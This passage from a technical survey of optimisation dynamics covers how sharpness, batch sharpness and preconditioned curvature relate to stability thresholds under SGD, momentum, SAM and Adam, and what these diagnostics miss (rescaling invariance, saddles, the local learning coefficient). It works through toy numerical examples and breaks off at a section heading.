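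Lower sharpness can also speed up training later. Cohen and colleagues show this with Scalar RMSProp, a variant of gradient descent that divides each step by a running average of the gradient's size. Oscillation makes the gradients larger, which reduces the effective step size until it settles at 2/S, where S is the sharpness. If the sharpness falls from 200 to 100, the effective step size doubles from 0.01 to 0.02. They compared the optimiser's central flow with a version that used the same step size but had no push towards lower sharpness. The version without the push lowered the loss faster at first but was slower over a longer period, because it entered sharper regions where it had to take smaller steps.

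Ordinary gradient descent has a fixed learning rate, so its steps cannot lengthen in this way. Choosing that rate involves a similar trade-off, though, because a higher rate moves the network faster but confines it to flatter regions. In the full-batch runs of Cohen and colleagues, higher learning rates usually lowered the loss faster as long as training did not diverge, so the gain in speed usually outweighed any slowing from the tighter limit. The formula with cos²φ also does not show that the limit slows a whole run, because it compares how fast the loss falls with and without the constraint at the same point. After a while, the constrained and unconstrained paths are at different points, with different gradients.

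In some runs, sharpness accounts for most of the movement. For example, the two-weight network with loss ½(1 − xy)² moved towards a flatter minimum whose loss was no lower than that of the minimum it started near, and its loss hardly changed overall. The central flow does not cover this run because it assumes that training starts with sharpness below 2/η, and this run started above that value.

### Deciding the question for a particular run

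For a small network trained with full-batch gradient descent, the following measurements distinguish the three meanings of the claim that sharpness drives training. They are most useful after the sharpness reaches 2/η.

1. Every few dozen steps, save two successive positions and compute the loss at both and at their midpoint. If the midpoint loss falls steadily while the ordinary loss jumps about, the jumps come from the oscillation.
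2. Compute f at one of the two positions and at the midpoint. If it drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0, the alignment comes from the oscillation. If it stays high, the top subspace may still offer real progress.
3. From one checkpoint, continue three copies with ordinary, top-only and bulk-only updates. Plot the midpoint loss and λ₁ for each. Steps along the sharpest directions lower the loss only if the top-only copy keeps improving after its oscillation has died out.
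4. At the midpoint, compute ∇S by differentiating uᵀHu with u held fixed, and find its cosine with ∇L. The value of 1 − cos²φ is the share of the unconstrained rate that remains. This works only with a single eigenvalue at the edge. With several, the calculation needs the full central flow.
5. Take half the distance between successive positions along u, square it, and average over at least one full rise and fall of the sharpness. If the result is close to −2∇L·∇S/‖∇S‖², with that formula averaged over the same steps, the push from the oscillation is large enough to explain the plateau.
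6. Continue another copy with half the learning rate. If its sharpness rises towards the new threshold and its path separates from the original, the old threshold was limiting the run.
7. Compare the losses of these last two copies on separate groups of examples, at equal values of η times the number of steps. Compute ∇ℓ·∇S for each group at the split, keeping the sign. Groups with a positive value should do better in the copy that stays at the edge. Repeat with several random seeds, because a group of 50 images can easily differ by chance.

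## Which curvature to measure with mini-batches, momentum or Adam

Comparing the full-batch sharpness λ₁ with 2/η tests stability only for plain gradient descent on the whole training set. With mini-batches, the curvature changes from one step to the next. Momentum changes the threshold. Adam rescales every parameter, so the steepest direction for Adam may not be the steepest direction of the loss. In each case, a run can be at its stability limit while λ₁ is far from 2/η.

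### How a run can be unstable below 2/η

For example, suppose a network with two parameters, x and y, is trained at a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. Half of the mini-batches have the loss 150x² and the other half 150y², so each batch has a curvature of 300 along one axis and 0 along the other. The full-batch loss is the average, 75x² + 75y², so its curvature is 150 in every direction.

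Full-batch descent multiplies both parameters by −0.5 at each step and converges. SGD multiplies one randomly chosen parameter by −2 at each step and leaves the other unchanged, so both grow without limit. The full-batch Hessian doesn't show this divergence, because averaging over the mini-batches halves the curvature that affects each SGD step.

Schmid and Murray estimate the size of the effect when batches differ less drastically. Along the top eigenvector, a step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηh, where h is the curvature of that batch. The average squared displacement therefore depends on the average of (1 − ηh)², which rises when h varies, even if its mean stays the same. The squared displacement remains finite only while λ₁ is below about

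2 / (η(1 + κ/B))

where B is the batch size and κ is the variance of the single-example curvatures divided by λ₁². With κ = 10 and η = 0.01, the limit is 196 for batches of 500 and 167 for batches of 50. A test on a small nonlinear network matched the predicted reduction.

This limit concerns an average over many runs, which a few extreme runs can dominate. Suppose the curvature for a single parameter is equally likely to be 50 or 250 at each step. At η = 0.01 the multipliers are 0.5 and −1.5, so the parameter's squared value, averaged over runs, grows by 25% per step. But a typical run has about as many steps at one curvature as at the other, and one step at each shrinks the parameter to 75% of its size. Most runs therefore converge, while a few grow enough to raise the average. Schmid and Murray note that typical runs can stay bounded somewhat above 2/η, and they leave open where between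 the two limits a real network settles.

### Batch sharpness

Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, proposed measuring the curvature that each step actually meets. Write g_B and H_B for the gradient and Hessian of one mini-batch. Batch sharpness is

average over B of (g_Bᵀ H_B g_B / ‖g_B‖²)

In the two-parameter example it is 300, well above the threshold of 200. It needs no eigenvectors, and Beneventano gives a short recipe for estimating it:

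```
repeat for M random mini-batches:
    g = gradient on the batch
    w = Hessian-vector product of g, on the same batch
    record (g · w) / (g · g)
return the mean of the recorded values
```

Batch sharpness has two definitions. The formula above averages the ratios, while one version of Andreyev and Beneventano's paper averages the numerator and the denominator separately and then divides. *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders* (2026) calls the second version the modified batch sharpness. The results differ when batches with longer gradients also have higher curvature. For the parameter with curvatures of 50 and 250, the average of ratios is 150 and the ratio of averages is 242. Published values therefore need to be accompanied by the definition used.

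The ratio of averages is easier to interpret. To second order, a step changes the loss on its own batch by −η‖g_B‖² + ½η²g_BᵀH_Bg_B. Averaged over batches, this change is negative when the ratio of averages is below 2/η, zero when it equals 2/η, and positive when it is above 2/η. In the last case, steps on average increase the loss even on the batches used to compute them.

Andreyev and Beneventano trained a perceptron, a five-layer convolutional network and a small residual network on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, using squared error. Batch sharpness rose and then hovered near 2/η, whatever the batch size. Full-batch sharpness stopped rising at about the same time but at a lower level, and this level was lower in runs with smaller batches.

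A plateau at 2/η is weak evidence by itself, because noise can hold other quantities there too. On average, an SGD step changes the full-batch loss by

−η‖∇L‖² + ½η² × average of (g_Bᵀ H g_B)

If the loss fluctuates around a constant level, the first- and second-order terms in its expected change cancel, so the average of g_BᵀHg_B divided by ‖∇L‖² must equal 2/η. This happens even on a quadratic with low curvature and a stable learning rate. Andreyev and Beneventano measured this ratio and found it near 2/η for most of training, including the period when sharpness was still rising.

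Their better evidence comes from stopping a run at a checkpoint and continuing it with a higher learning rate or smaller batches. If batch sharpness had already reached 2/η, the loss spiked and the network moved to a flatter region. If it had not, the oscillations grew a little and settled. Full-batch sharpness was below both the old and the new thresholds, so it could not have predicted the spikes. Lowering the learning rate or enlarging the batches made sharpness rise again, as it does in full-batch training. But after a cut in the learning rate, λ₁ settled lower than it would have in a run that used the smaller rate throughout, so its final level depends on the run's history.

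They also prove that, on a local quadratic approximation, the average squared length of the mini-batch gradients grows exponentially once batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by a small margin. The proof does not explain why training brings batch sharpness to 2/η. All their experiments use image classification, mostly at a fixed learning rate.

### The gap between sharpness and 2/η

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derive a formula for how far full-batch sharpness stays below the threshold. They add mini-batch noise to the self-stabilisation equations, with p, q, α and β as before (displacement along the top eigenvector u, excess sharpness, rate of progressive sharpening and squared length of ∇S). Each step now gives p a random kick:

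p → −(1 + ηq)p − ηζ

Here ζ is the noise in the gradient along u, with variance σ². For sharpness to stay level, the average of p² must still be 2α/β, as in full-batch training. But noise now supplies some of that oscillation, so the valley no longer has to be unstable to keep it going. Setting the average of p² equal before and after a step gives

p² = (1 + ηq)²p² + η²σ²

For small ηq, the solution is q = −ησ²/(2p²). Substituting p² = 2α/β gives the stochastic sharpness gap:

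gap = ηβσ² / (4α)

Smaller batches have noisier gradients, so the gap should be larger. Since σ² is proportional to 1/B, the gap should be too, provided α and β do not change with batch size.

The main test used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 units, at η = 0.01. These are the levels at which full-batch sharpness settled:

| Training | Sharpness |
|---|---|
| Full batch | 207.8 |
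| Mini-batches of 1,000 | 207.4 |
| Mini-batches of 50 | 190.8 |

The effect was much larger in a convolutional network, where curvature fell from about 202 in full-batch training to about 131 with batches of 50. In the tanh network, the gap relative to the full-batch level shrank with batch size B as B^−1.27, faster than the predicted B^−1. The noise variance shrank as B^−1.21. Some of the extra steepness may come from drawing each batch without replacement, which makes a large batch from a small dataset less noisy than the 1/B rule implies.

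The test supports the dependence on batch size but not the formula's absolute value. At the network's position on the side of the valley, α was often negative, as Wang and Roberts had also found. Liao and colleagues note that the formula needs the value of α in the middle of the valley. With α, β and σ² fixed, the gap should also grow with η, but with batches of 200 it fell from 4.27 at η = 0.005 to 2.29 at η = 0.02. Liao and colleagues suggest that α and β change because a lower learning rate lets the network settle in a sharper region. That is plausible, but it means the formula cannot predict the effect of η without new measurements.

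The batch-sharpness figures fit the 2/η rule only loosely. With batches of 100, batch sharpness was about 183 and full-batch sharpness was about 200, whereas Andreyev and Beneventano generally found batch sharpness to be the higher of the two.

The two groups also disagree about how the gap varies with batch size. Andreyev and Beneventano plotted it for several architectures and found no consistent power law. They also doubt that gradient noise is enough to produce the gap. They compared SGD at batch size 16 with full-batch gradient descent plus artificial noise. Sharpness settled below 2/η when the noise came from randomly reweighting the training examples, which varies the curvature as well as the gradient, but rose to 2/η when they added Gaussian noise to the gradient alone.

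That comparison is weaker evidence against the formula than it seems. One of the Gaussian versions had equal variance in all directions, so almost none of it lay along u, and the formula would predict almost no gap. The other kept each parameter's variance but dropped the correlations between parameters, which concentrate noise along a top eigenvector. A fairer control would add Gaussian noise with the full covariance of the mini-batch gradients. If sharpness still rose to 2/η, variation in curvature would have to be the main cause.

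In Schmid and Murray's equations, varying curvature lowers the threshold, and gradient noise enlarges the oscillation that pushes sharpness down. They consider a formula based only on the sharpest direction incomplete, because mini-batch noise also moves the network along other directions, and this movement changes the sharpness too.

### Noise in the top subspace as a force on sharpness

The push from these other directions can be written down. Schmid and Murray find that if the network is scattered around an average position w with covariance C, then to leading order w descends

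L(w) + ½ × trace of (C H(w))

The second term extends the central flow's penalty on sharpness to every direction in which the network is scattered.

Schmid and Murray tested this on a small network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They trained 256 copies from the same starting point with different mini-batches. Their equations predicted the average position over 200 steps to within the sampling error. Leaving out the covariance term made the prediction worse, increasingly so as the batches got smaller.

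*Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* (ICML 2026) applies the same idea only to the subspace spanned by the top k eigenvectors. Averaging the gradient over fluctuations in this subspace gives a correction that lowers the top k eigenvalues. Adding this correction to full-batch gradient descent made its sharpness follow that of SGD more closely.

This intervention is useful because the corrected run uses no mini-batches. The result suggests that a steady force can reproduce much of the effect of noise on sharpness. It also gives the top subspace a role, even though steps inside it make little lasting progress on the loss. The match is closer but still not exact, and a correction built from fluctuations inside the top subspace leaves out whatever the bulk contributes.

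### Momentum and sharpness-aware minimisation

Momentum keeps a running sum of past gradients and steps along that sum:

s → β₁s + g
θ → θ − ηs

The momentum coefficient β₁ is typically 0.9. When full-batch training oscillates along a direction, successive gradients have opposite signs and partly cancel in the momentum sum. If the oscillation has constant size, this sum is g(1 − β₁ + β₁² − …) = g/(1 + β₁), where g is the current gradient. The steps are shorter than without momentum, which raises the curvature at which training becomes unstable from 2/η to 2(1 + β₁)/η. With η = 0.01 and β₁ = 0.9, this threshold is 380 instead of 200.

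With small batches, momentum has the opposite effect. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* that batch sharpness then settles near 2(1 − β₁)/η, which is only 20 in the same example. The noise in one batch's gradient is unrelated to the noise in the next, so it stays in the running sum instead of canceling. It eventually moves the parameters by η(1 + β₁ + β₁² + …) = η/(1 − β₁) times its size, ten times as far as without momentum. Their linear analysis confirms that this longer effective step sets the limit when noise dominates.

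For a perceptron trained on 8,000 images, "small" meant batches of 16 or fewer. The plateau rises gradually from its small-batch value to its large-batch value over a wide range of batch sizes, and Andreyev and colleagues place much of ordinary CIFAR-10 training in that range. A momentum run at a moderate batch size therefore has no single reference line to plot against batch sharpness, and the restart test is more reliable there than any formula. Andreyev and colleagues have not proved that exceeding the plateau makes training with momentum unstable, and they treat batch sharpness as an indicator in this setting.

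With a batch size of 4, SGD with momentum of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.001 reached about the same λ₁ as plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.01. But their paths through parameter space separated, so two runs can have the same curvature limit and find different solutions.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) has a lower threshold because it computes each gradient at the uphill point θ + ρg/‖g‖, a distance ρ away. On a quadratic loss, this multiplies the gradient's component along eigenvector i by 1 + ρλ_i/‖g‖, so the stability condition becomes

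λ₁(1 + ρλ₁/‖g‖) < 2/η

For SAM with η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, sharpness must stay below about 54 when the gradient has length 1, and below about 19 when it has length 0.1. The limit tightens as the gradient shrinks, so late in training a SAM run can be at its edge of stability with a sharpness one-tenth of 2/η.

### Adam and the preconditioned Hessian

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

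m → β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v → β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
θ → θ − ηm/(√v + ε)

The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero, which matters only early in training. Dividing by √v gives parameters with small gradients relatively long steps.

Put the values √v + ε on the diagonal of a matrix P. The preconditioned Hessian is

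P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2)

which divides the entry in row i and column j by the square root of P_i P_j. This is the Hessian in rescaled coordinates in which Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum. Its largest eigenvalue, the preconditioned sharpness, is the curvature that limits Adam.

The threshold follows from the same cancellation as before. In a steady side-to-side oscillation, m is g(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁), or g/19 when β₁ = 0.9. Each step is 1/19 as long as it would be without momentum, so the curvature threshold is 19 times as high, at 38/η.

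Ordinary sharpness can point to the wrong parameter altogether. Suppose that η = 0.001, so the threshold is 38,000, and that two parameters do not interact:

| Parameter | Ordinary curvature | √v | Preconditioned curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| b | 5 | 0.0001 | 50,000 |

Adam is very stable along a, the direction of the ordinary Hessian's top eigenvector, but unstable along b, where the curvature is a twentieth as large. A plot of λ₁ against 2/η would show 100 against 2,000 and wrongly suggest that the run was stable.

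Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, tested such thresholds on a five-layer tanh perceptron, using full-batch training and 13 optimisers. While each run was near its edge, the median preconditioned sharpness with Adam was 0.96 times its threshold, and the median ordinary sharpness with momentum was 0.95 times its threshold. The match was less exact for plain gradient descent, where the ratio of sharpness to 2/η ranged from 0.90 to 1.62 and mostly increased with the learning rate. AdaGrad, an older optimiser that adds up all past squared gradients instead of averaging recent ones, reached 21 times its threshold.

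Their explanation is that the threshold describes the steepest direction, and an optimiser need not be moving along it. They propose a different measure. If u is the update before multiplying by η, and g the gradient, then

ζ = η uᵀHu / (2gᵀu)

with H averaged along the step. (This ζ is unrelated to the noise in the gap formula.) The loss falls if ζ is below 1 and rises if it is above. This measure removed most of the differences between optimisers, with medians no higher than about 1.

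That agreement follows partly from how ζ is defined. The change in loss is exactly −ηgᵀu(1 − ζ), so ζ is close to 1 whenever a step changes the loss by much less than the slope alone predicts. Any large oscillation around a slowly falling average has this effect, and mini-batch noise could too. So ζ is a good measure of how much curvature cancels the change predicted by the slope, but weaker evidence that instability is the cause.

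Mini-batches may also change Adam's threshold. Adam multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β₁, so noise in one gradient eventually moves the parameters by η times its rescaled size, without tenfold amplification. If the small-batch rule for momentum also applies to Adam, preconditioned batch sharpness would settle near 2/η instead of 38/η. This is a guess, because Andreyev and colleagues derived the rule for momentum without rescaling.

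| Training method | Curvature to measure | Threshold | Value for η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | λ₁ | 2/η | 200 |
| SGD | Batch sharpness | 2/η | 200 |
| Full batch, momentum 0.9 | λ₁ | 2(1 + β₁)/η | 380 |
| Full batch, Nesterov momentum 0.9 | λ₁ | 2(1 + β₁)/(η(1 + 2β₁)) | 136 |
| Small batches, either momentum | Batch sharpness | 2(1 − β₁)/η | 20 |
| Full batch, Adam | Preconditioned sharpness | 38/η | 3,800 |

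Nesterov momentum, in the fourth row, computes the gradient at the point to which momentum alone would carry the parameters.

Rescaling also changes how far Adam moves in steep and shallow directions. Song and colleagues measured the effective learning rate in each subspace, which is the distance an update moves the parameters within that subspace per unit of gradient there. For gradient descent with η = 0.01, the effective rate was 0.0100 in both the top and the bulk subspace. For Adam with momentum, it was 0.0004 in the top subspace and 2.66 in the bulk, more than 6,000 times as large. A gradient that lies almost entirely in the top subspace can therefore produce an Adam update that lies mostly in the bulk, so one can infer very little about where Adam moves the network from the gradient's alignment.

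### How the top eigenvector moves under each optimiser

Marjankowska and colleagues compared how the leading eigenvector changes under SGD, SAM and Adam. They trained their 89,610-parameter classifier for 100,000 steps on batches of 128, from five random starting points. Their first measure, displacement, is the squared distance between the eigenvectors at two times, divided by N. For unit vectors this equals 2(1 − c)/N, where c is the cosine of the angle between them. Their baseline was the average displacement between the leading eigenvectors of separately initialised networks.

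Early in training, the eigenvector turned quickly under SGD, Adam and SAM. Later, it turned more slowly the longer the network had trained, a pattern physicists call ageing when it occurs in glass. Under SGD, the displacement levelled off below the baseline, so the eigenvector stayed partly aligned with its earlier direction. Under Adam, the displacement came close to the baseline, so almost none of that alignment remained. SAM was in between.

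The second measure is localisation, the sum of the fourth powers of the unit eigenvector's entries. It equals 1/n when the eigenvector is spread evenly over n parameters. Under Adam it rose to about 0.1, the value for an even spread over ten of the 89,610 parameters. Under SGD it fell towards 1/89,610, the value for an even spread over all of them, and under SAM it ended slightly higher than under SGD. These patterns held across most learning rates and batch sizes, but not in full-batch training.

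The optimisers clearly differ, but this does not show that Adam's stability limit keeps moving from one small group of weights to another, because these eigenvectors belong to the ordinary Hessian. Adam takes short steps along parameters with large gradients, so it can remain stable at very high ordinary curvature there, and a localised top eigenvector may only mark those parameters. The displacement may also overstate how much the eigenvectors turn, because Adam's leading eigenvalues on handwritten digits were very close together, which makes single eigenvectors unreliable. Repeating both measurements on the preconditioned Hessian and adding the subspace overlap would resolve much of this uncertainty.

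### A loss spike with no change in the Hessian

One cause of Adam's familiar loss spikes is that v is out of date. When the gradient along a steep direction stays small for a long time, v decays and the steps along that direction get longer. Eventually the preconditioned curvature passes its threshold and the parameters start to oscillate. Because v is an average over many past steps, it lags behind the growing gradient.

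Two parameters are enough to reproduce this:

L = 50x² + 0.02y

The Hessian is constant, with a curvature of 100 along x and zero along y. Adam runs with η = 0.01, β₂ = 0.99 and no momentum (β₁ = 0), so the threshold for preconditioned curvature is 2/η = 200. The example starts at x = 0.0001 and y = 1, when v for x has decayed to 0.25 and the preconditioned curvature along x is 100/√0.25 = 200. The gradient along y is constant and v for y has settled at its square, so y falls by 0.01 at every step.

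| Step | Preconditioned curvature along x | Size of gradient along x | f, for k = 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 201 | 0.010 | 0.20 | 0.0200 |
| 10 | 211 | 0.017 | 0.43 | 0.0180 |
| 20 | 222 | 0.077 | 0.94 | 0.0160 |
| 27 | 228 | 0.369 | 0.997 | 0.0153 |
| 34 | 200 | 1.42 | 0.9998 | 0.0233 |
| 40 | 181 | 0.663 | 0.999 | 0.0142 |
| 50 | 188 | 0.106 | 0.97 | 0.0101 |

The loss keeps falling for more than 20 steps after x becomes unstable. Meanwhile, the gradient turns towards the top eigenvector, and f rises from 0.20 to almost 1. The loss starts to rise only around step 27. By then the gradient along x is large enough to stop v from decaying, and at step 34 v has grown enough to bring the curvature back to 200. The oscillation then dies out. Once the gradient is small again, v starts to decay again and the next spike begins to build.

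Ordinary sharpness stays at 100 throughout, half of 2/η, so you could not predict the spike from a plot of it. f rises before the spike, but in a real run a high f can have several other causes, including mini-batch noise.

Spikes under Adam can also have other causes. The loss itself may have become more curved, as in progressive sharpening, or several unusually sharp mini-batches may have come in a row, which is how Andreyev and Beneventano explain many spikes in SGD. To distinguish the decay of v from a rise in the curvature of the loss, one can save two checkpoints, one well before the spike and one just before the loss rises, and compute the preconditioned sharpness with the later Hessian and the earlier v, then with the earlier Hessian and the later v. If only the second combination exceeds the threshold, the decay of v caused the spike, and if only the first does, the rise in curvature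 did. To test for sharp mini-batches, one can replay the steps before the spike from the same starting point with different batches and check whether the spike disappears.

### Language models

Eigenvalue methods need Hessian-vector products, and even one of these takes a lot of computation in a large language model. Critical sharpness avoids them. It is defined as 2/η_c, where η_c is the learning rate at which a step in the direction of the optimiser's next update would stop lowering the loss. Finding η_c only requires computing the loss at a few trial step lengths, and researchers have measured critical sharpness in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

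On a quadratic, critical sharpness equals uᵀHu/(gᵀu), so the ratio η/η_c is the same as Lee and Lee's ζ. Critical sharpness includes the effects of momentum and Adam's rescaling because it uses the actual update, but it responds late. In the spike example, it is about 2 at step 0, although the preconditioned curvature is already above 200, because hardly any of the update lies along x. It reaches 88 at step 20 and passes 200 at step 26, just before the loss rises. A low critical sharpness therefore does not rule out an unstable direction that the update hardly moves along yet.

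The small-network results may not carry over to language models. The clearest plateaus come from squared error and a constant learning rate, while language models usually train on cross-entropy with Adam and a learning rate that changes during the run, so the threshold moves too. With cross-entropy on 5,000 images, the sharpness of Liao and colleagues' convolutional network never reached the threshold of 200. It peaked at around 95 and fell to about 15, whatever the batch size. They attribute the fall to the network fitting its small dataset almost perfectly. A language model that sees most of its text only once cannot do that, so its sharpness need not fall in the same way.

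Measurements of critical sharpness at 7 billion parameters show that the diagnostic is computationally practical at that scale, but a plateau near 2/η would not by itself show that instability limits training. The restart test would provide stronger evidence without needing the Hessian. It involves continuing training from a checkpoint at a slightly higher learning rate and comparing the loss with that of a copy trained at the original rate on the same sequence of batches.

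## What the two diagnostics leave out

Measuring the right curvature for an optimiser shows whether a run is near its stability limit, but not what the network has learned, how it will leave a plateau in the loss, or how well it will do on new data. People often use sharpness and the alignment fraction to answer the last three questions too.

### The same function with different weights

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, worked out how rescaling a hidden ReLU unit changes the derivatives of the loss without changing the network's function. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by r and dividing its outgoing weights by r divides the gradient along the incoming weights by r and multiplies it along the outgoing weights by r. Each entry of the Hessian is multiplied by the product of the gradient's scaling factors for its row and column.

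A network with one hidden unit is enough to show the effect. The unit has two incoming weights, u and v, and one outgoing weight, a, so the network's output is a × max(0, ux₁ + vx₂). The two training examples have inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and targets 0.998 and 1.001, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. All three versions below output 1 on both examples, so their errors are identical.

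| u and v | a | Sharpness λ₁ | Second eigenvalue | f, for k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 18.1 | 0.11 | 0.95 |

The gradient lies almost entirely along the top eigenvector in the third version and hardly at all in the first, although the two networks produce the same output for every input. A difference in f between two networks may therefore be due entirely to how their weights are scaled.

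Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has equivalent minima that are arbitrarily sharp. Looking at more eigenvalues does not avoid the problem, because rescaling the weights of a deep ReLU network can make all the non-zero eigenvalues arbitrarily large at once, except for at most as many as there are weights in the smallest layer. Changing the variables gives even more freedom to alter the curvature. Weight normalisation, for example, stores the length and direction of a weight vector separately, which changes the curvature without changing what the network can compute.

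One remedy is to measure relative rather than absolute changes in the weights. Multiplying each Hessian entry by the two weights it refers to, and each gradient entry by its own weight, cancels the factors of r. All three versions then have eigenvalues of about 3, 1 and 0, and an f of 0.25. However, this makes a weight of zero appear to have no curvature.

Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, takes a more general approach, treating all rescaled copies of a network as a single point and measuring the trace of the Hessian on the space of these points. The result is unaffected by rescaling but still depends on how distance is defined in that space.

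The best reply to Dinh's objection is that the optimiser acts on the actual weights. With a learning rate of 0.2, the stability threshold is 10, so gradient descent is stable in the first two versions and unstable in the third. The three versions would also learn differently. Gradient descent reduces the error that the two examples share at a speed proportional to the first eigenvalue, and the difference between their errors at a speed proportional to the second. These speeds are almost equal in the first version but differ by a factor of 163 in the third. Sharpness is therefore useful for predicting stability because it depends on the coordinates, and this dependence is a defect only when someone uses sharpness to judge the function.

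Invariant measures are limited for the same reason. Miyagawa proves that stable SGD implies a bound on the invariant flatness, but the theorem covers SGD in the space of merged copies, not ordinary SGD, which moves through the raw weights.

### Plateaus and negative curvature

Rescaling changes the sizes of the eigenvalues but not how many are positive, negative or zero. The negative eigenvalues can matter most when the loss is barely falling, and a list of the largest eigenvalues leaves them out.

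The two-weight network with loss ½(1 − ab)² has a saddle at a = b = 0, where the Hessian has eigenvalue 1 along (1, −1) and −1 along (1, 1). If gradient descent starts at a = 0.02 and b = 0 with η = 0.1, each step at first shrinks the component along (1, −1) by a tenth and enlarges the component along (1, 1) by a tenth.

| Step | Loss | λ₁ | Smallest eigenvalue | f, for k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
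| 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.496 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.00 |
| 40 | 0.341 | 0.83 | −0.48 | 0.00 |
| 47 | 0.147 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| 48 | 0.120 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 0.002 | 1.79 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

The loss hardly moves for 20 steps and then drops. Neither diagnostic predicts the drop. Sharpness stays far below the threshold of 20, and f is close to zero while the network makes 70% of its progress, because that progress is along the other eigenvector. At step 48, f jumps from 0 to 1. The network is still moving in the same direction, but that direction has just become the more curved of the two.

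Many pictures of the loss surface show a slice along two random directions, which can also hide a saddle. *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* (Böttcher and Wheeler, 2023) shows that the curvature of such a slice is, on average, proportional to the sum of all the eigenvalues. That sum is zero at the saddle above, so the average slice looks flat. Böttcher and Wheeler recommend plotting the loss along the eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues instead.

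The bulk of a trained network's Hessian spectrum usually contains many small negative eigenvalues, so a negative eigenvalue does not always mark an important escape direction. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, identify a case in which one negative eigenvalue stands out from the bulk and its eigenvector points towards something the network has yet to learn. Their inputs are random vectors with d entries, and the target depends on only a few hidden directions in the input space. They train the first layer of a two-layer network by full-batch gradient descent.

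Some hidden directions are easy to learn because the gradient points towards them from the start, but others are hard. For example, suppose the target is z², where z is the input's component along one hidden direction. Positive and negative values of z give the same target, so their effects on the gradient almost cancel while the network's weights are nearly perpendicular to that direction. Random weights are nearly perpendicular to it when d is large.

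Training then has two phases. At first the gradients are large, and the network learns the easy directions. Montanari and Wang prove that, in the limit of large d, no fixed number of steps makes any progress on the hard ones. In the second phase the gradient is small, and what happens depends on the Hessian. If the number of training examples per input dimension is above a threshold, the Hessian develops a negative eigenvalue separate from the bulk, and its eigenvector points partly along the hard directions. Below the threshold, no such eigenvector exists. For a single neuron learning z², Montanari and Wang predict a threshold of about 6 examples per dimension, which matches their simulations.

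This could explain a form of grokking, in which a network's performance on new data improves long after its performance on the training data. In one run with 5,000 input dimensions and 87,500 examples, the training loss fell while the test loss stayed near its initial value, because the neuron was fitting accidental patterns in the training set. Much later, its weights turned towards the hidden direction, and the gap between the two losses closed. The delay should be longer near the threshold, where the negative eigenvalue has barely separated from the bulk.

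Montanari and Wang proved that the spectrum changes, but they link this change to the later phase of training only through a heuristic argument and simulations. The example is also milder than the best-known cases of grokking, in which the network first reaches near-perfect training accuracy. Here both losses ended at about 0.6, because one neuron cannot reproduce a square exactly.

Checking for this mechanism takes little extra work on a small network. At a plateau, one can compute the few most negative eigenvalues along with the largest, and measure the share of the gradient that lies along each of their eigenvectors. If one negative eigenvalue is well separated from the others and the gradient's share along its eigenvector grows from one checkpoint to the next, the network is probably leaving a saddle.

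### Where the Hessian is zero

When an eigenvalue is exactly zero, the Hessian cannot show whether the loss is completely flat in that direction or rises slowly. Compare two losses at the origin:

L₁ = ½x²
L₂ = ½x² + y⁴

The Hessians of L₁ and L₂ both have eigenvalues 1 and 0, but L₁ doesn't depend on y, while L₂ has a single minimum. y has to stay within 0.1 of zero to keep the second term of L₂ below 0.0001.

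The local learning coefficient is a measure of flatness that includes such higher-order terms. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings fit equally well. Around a minimum, the volume of the region where the loss is within ε of its lowest value shrinks roughly as ε^c as ε approaches zero, and c is the coefficient. A quadratic direction adds ½ to c because the region's width along that direction is proportional to the square root of ε. A direction that rises as y⁴ adds ¼, and a completely flat one adds nothing, so c is ½ for L₁ and ¾ for L₂. A low coefficient means that many nearby settings are almost equally good.

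In *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, Muta and Imaizumi (2026) formally define c using the integral of (L − L_min)^s over a small ball around the minimum, where L is the expected loss on new data. When this integral is extended to negative values of s, it blows up at certain points, and c is the distance from zero to the nearest one. For example, if L − L_min = y⁴, the integral of y^(4s) from y = 0 to y = 1 is 1/(4s + 1), which blows up at s = −¼, so c = ¼.

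They prove that, for smooth enough losses, the number of non-zero Hessian eigenvalues at a minimum is at most 2c. In one of their examples, a two-layer linear network has 3 inputs, 2 hidden units and 10 outputs, but needs only one hidden unit. If all the weights into and out of the spare unit are zero, the Hessian has 12 non-zero eigenvalues, while 2c is 14. Changing the spare unit's weights raises the loss only if both the incoming and outgoing weights change, and the loss then rises with the fourth power of the distance moved. The Hessian measures only second-order changes, so it misses this rise, and the eigenvalue count falls below 2c.

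Unlike sharpness, the coefficient stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, including the rescaling of a ReLU unit. But it doesn't depend on the function alone, since a different setting of the weights in the same linear network computes the same function with a coefficient of 10.5 instead of 7. The theorem also excludes ReLU networks, and Muta and Imaizumi's experiments on such networks did not clearly support the bound.

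### A change of structure in a toy network

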